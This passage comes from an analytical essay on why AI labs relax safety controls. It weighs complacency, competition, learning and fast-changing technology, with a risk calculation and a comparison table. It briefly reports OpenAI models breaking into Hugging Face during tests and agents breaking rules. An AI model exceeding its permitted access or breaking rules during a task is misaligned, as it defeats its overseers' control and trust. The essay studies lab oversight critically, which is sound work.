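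But managers may see the risk clearly and accept it. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization of deviance with the "amoral calculator" model, in which people knowingly trade safety for some other benefit. In a more sympathetic version of that choice, a lab accepts more risk because it believes that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic's February 2026 policy looks more like that sympathetic version than like complacency, since the company loosened its promise to stop while admitting that it could no longer argue strongly that biological risks were low.

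### Learning from releases

Labs may also relax controls because they have learned something. In 2025, OpenAI defended gradual deployment by arguing that a lab learns from releasing one system how to make the next one safe. If a test has never found anything that was missed by a test that takes less work, it is sensible to drop it and put the effort into better tests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer broader support for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to find and correct failures. If they are right, developers could reasonably relax their early caution about a model as they learn how people use it, though Narayanan and Kapoor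 don't defend any particular cut in testing.

Their comparison also supports Leveson's account. If AI is a normal technology, the companies that build it are presumably subject to the same pressures as airlines and chemical plants. Slow adoption by customers doesn't protect against accidents inside a lab. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests, so how quickly hospitals or banks adopt AI made no difference.

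How much a lab can learn from experience depends on the kind of harm. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and delay new features once it exceeds that limit. This lets them take more risk when the service is doing well, without relying on a feeling that all is well. It works because outages are common enough to count. Labs can learn about rude answers, wrong answers and many kinds of misuse the same way. They can't learn the rate of catastrophes this way, because they would have to suffer several first.

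Kroll and colleagues see a similar limitation in all studies of risk reduction, because problems that nobody has observed may still exist. So the argument for gradual deployment is good for frequent, visible harms but weak for the rare, severe harms that safety frameworks mainly address.

### Public warnings and the 2026 incidents

Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are much more self-aware about these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Labs employ safety teams and publish research on how their models might deceive them, and some of their leaders have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. It seems odd to call such people complacent.

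Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The *Challenger* disaster is some evidence for this, since engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against the launch the night before and managers overruled them. A lab that is right about the danger of AI in general can also misjudge one of its own controls. OpenAI knew enough about the risk of hacking to test for it, but paid too little attention to monitoring the tests.

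Even so, the objection rules out the idea that uneventful years simply persuaded labs that AI was becoming safe. If they had, the labs' published estimates of the danger should have fallen, but the estimates for hacking and biology rose. Any complacency must therefore concern particular controls, which outsiders know the least about.

Another objection is that the argument is out of date, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had a clean record since July 2026 and OpenAI has tightened its controls. But Marais and Leveson's account of complacency includes this stage, in which oversight returns after enough accidents. If they are right, labs will loosen it again after a year or two without serious trouble, so that later period will be a better test of whether the pattern fits.

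The tightening is evidence against an explanation based on competition alone. OpenAI still had rivals in August 2026 but paused its largest training run, which suggests that incidents affect a lab's decisions even when commercial pressure continues. A lab that was simply learning would also have paused, and one that feared regulators might have too. The earlier record was also less clean than it looked, since OpenAI staff had noticed agents breaking rules in May.

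### When the system changes faster than the record

Suppose a lab released an unchanged system 20 times under the same conditions without causing serious harm. The 95% upper bound on the risk of serious harm per release would be 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At any higher risk, 20 harmless releases in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 harmless releases. If people noticed only half of all serious harms, 20 releases with no noticed harm would leave the bound at about 28%.

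The calculation treats each release as a single trial, which fits harms that depend on something every copy of a model shares, such as a dangerous ability that nobody has yet worked out how to use. For harms that arise separately in individual conversations, though, a single week of ChatGPT use is an enormous sample.

For those harms, the bigger problem is that labs release a more capable system every few months rather than the same one 20 times. If no evidence of safety carried over from one model to the next, each would start without a record, and a single uneventful release would rule out only risks above 95%. Some evidence does carry over, because successive models share training methods and safeguards. But nobody knows how much, and the abilities that matter most are the ones the previous model lacked.

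Other industries have made this mistake with much smaller changes. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a flight control system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, where the system differed in ways pilots didn't know about. Leveson describes a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands that exploded in 2014. Scientists had shown that the catalyst in its reactor would not react with a chemical used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the test. Similar incidents at other Shell sites had ended without an explosion.

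Marais and Leveson describe a separate loop in which technology advances faster than people's understanding of it, while safety practices that suited the old technology stay in place and gradually stop working. Leveson makes a related point in the first chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, under the heading of a reduced ability to learn from experience. She writes that early in the twentieth century, a basic technical discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product. By the time of her book it took two or three years, which is too short for engineers to learn how a design behaves before people depend on it. Frontier labs now turn discoveries into products even faster.

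In this loop, a lab could become less safe without relaxing any control or dropping any test, because its tests measure past dangers rather than new ones. This seems to fit the Hugging Face incident better than complacency from past success does. OpenAI's models could do things that its controls had not been designed to stop, and the company's account doesn't mention staff relaxing any controls because earlier tests had gone well.

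Past success may have made OpenAI's process model inaccurate, or the technology may have changed faster than OpenAI updated the model. Leveson's definition of complacency covers both cases, since it doesn't depend on why the process model is wrong, but the remedies differ. If past success is the cause, a lab should keep controls that seem unnecessary, but if the technology changed too fast, keeping the old controls will not be enough, and the lab needs either new ones or more time between AI models.

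### Learning or erosion?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for whether a lab is learning or its norms are eroding. Changes to its policies should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events if its norms are eroding. With erosion, the policies' language should also become more permissive, and provisions about rivals should become entrenched.

The record since 2019 is mixed. OpenAI's shorter tests and its clause about rivals, both from April 2025, followed competition and are evidence of erosion. Anthropic's 2026 policy also has an appendix about competitors, though the company cited unclear test results among its reasons for the revision. The stricter safeguards that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 are evidence of learning, as are OpenAI's pause and its shelved model in 2026. Labs generally loosened their safety practices under pressure from rivals and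 tightened them after bad news about safety.

Two cases don't fit the pattern because in both, OpenAI cited safety information as a reason to relax restrictions. It released the full GPT-2 after months of research into misuse, and Altman announced looser restrictions on ChatGPT after what he described as a successful repair. Barkett and colleagues expect learning to qualify or strengthen a lab's thresholds, so their account hardly allows for a lab that rightly removes a control after discovering it is useless.

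The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some rival releases a model every few weeks and almost any policy change will come soon after a release. To show a connection, researchers would have to compare the gaps between releases and policy changes with what chance would produce, and there are too few policy changes for that.

The test cannot separate complacency from competition either, because Barkett and colleagues count both false assurance and production pressure as parts of normalization. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to check whether controls weaken when rivals are doing nothing unusual.

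| Explanation | When controls weaken | The lab's own estimate of risk | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency from past success | After uneventful periods | Falls without new evidence about the control | Controls return, then loosen again |
| Production pressure | When rivals or costs press | May stay high | Pressure to cut remains |
| Justified learning | After evidence that a control adds little | Falls for a reason the lab can show | The lab repairs what failed |
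| Understanding lags behind technology | New abilities outgrow unchanged controls | Too low for the newest system | The lab adds controls it had not known it needed |

The most useful evidence would be dated risk estimates that labs recorded before they changed a control. If an estimate fell after several uneventful releases and nobody had tested the control, that would point to complacency. If the estimate stayed high and the lab cut the control anyway, competition would be the better explanation. Researchers could also look at controls that barely slow a lab down, such as drills for shutting down an experiment. Competition gives managers little reason to neglect these controls, so if they lapse during periods without incidents, false reassurance is a more likely cause.

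It isn't clear that labs keep such records. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used methods derived partly from Leveson's to analyse a generic frontier lab, reconstructed from published safety frameworks, other public documents and the law. It found reviewers for individual code changes but no feedback on how far a lab's policies had drifted in total. It also found a named authority that could expand a model's internal use before an audit, but none that could reduce it. These are gaps in what labs publish, and somebody inside a lab may well be responsible for tracking the total drift and for reducing internal use, but outsiders can't check.
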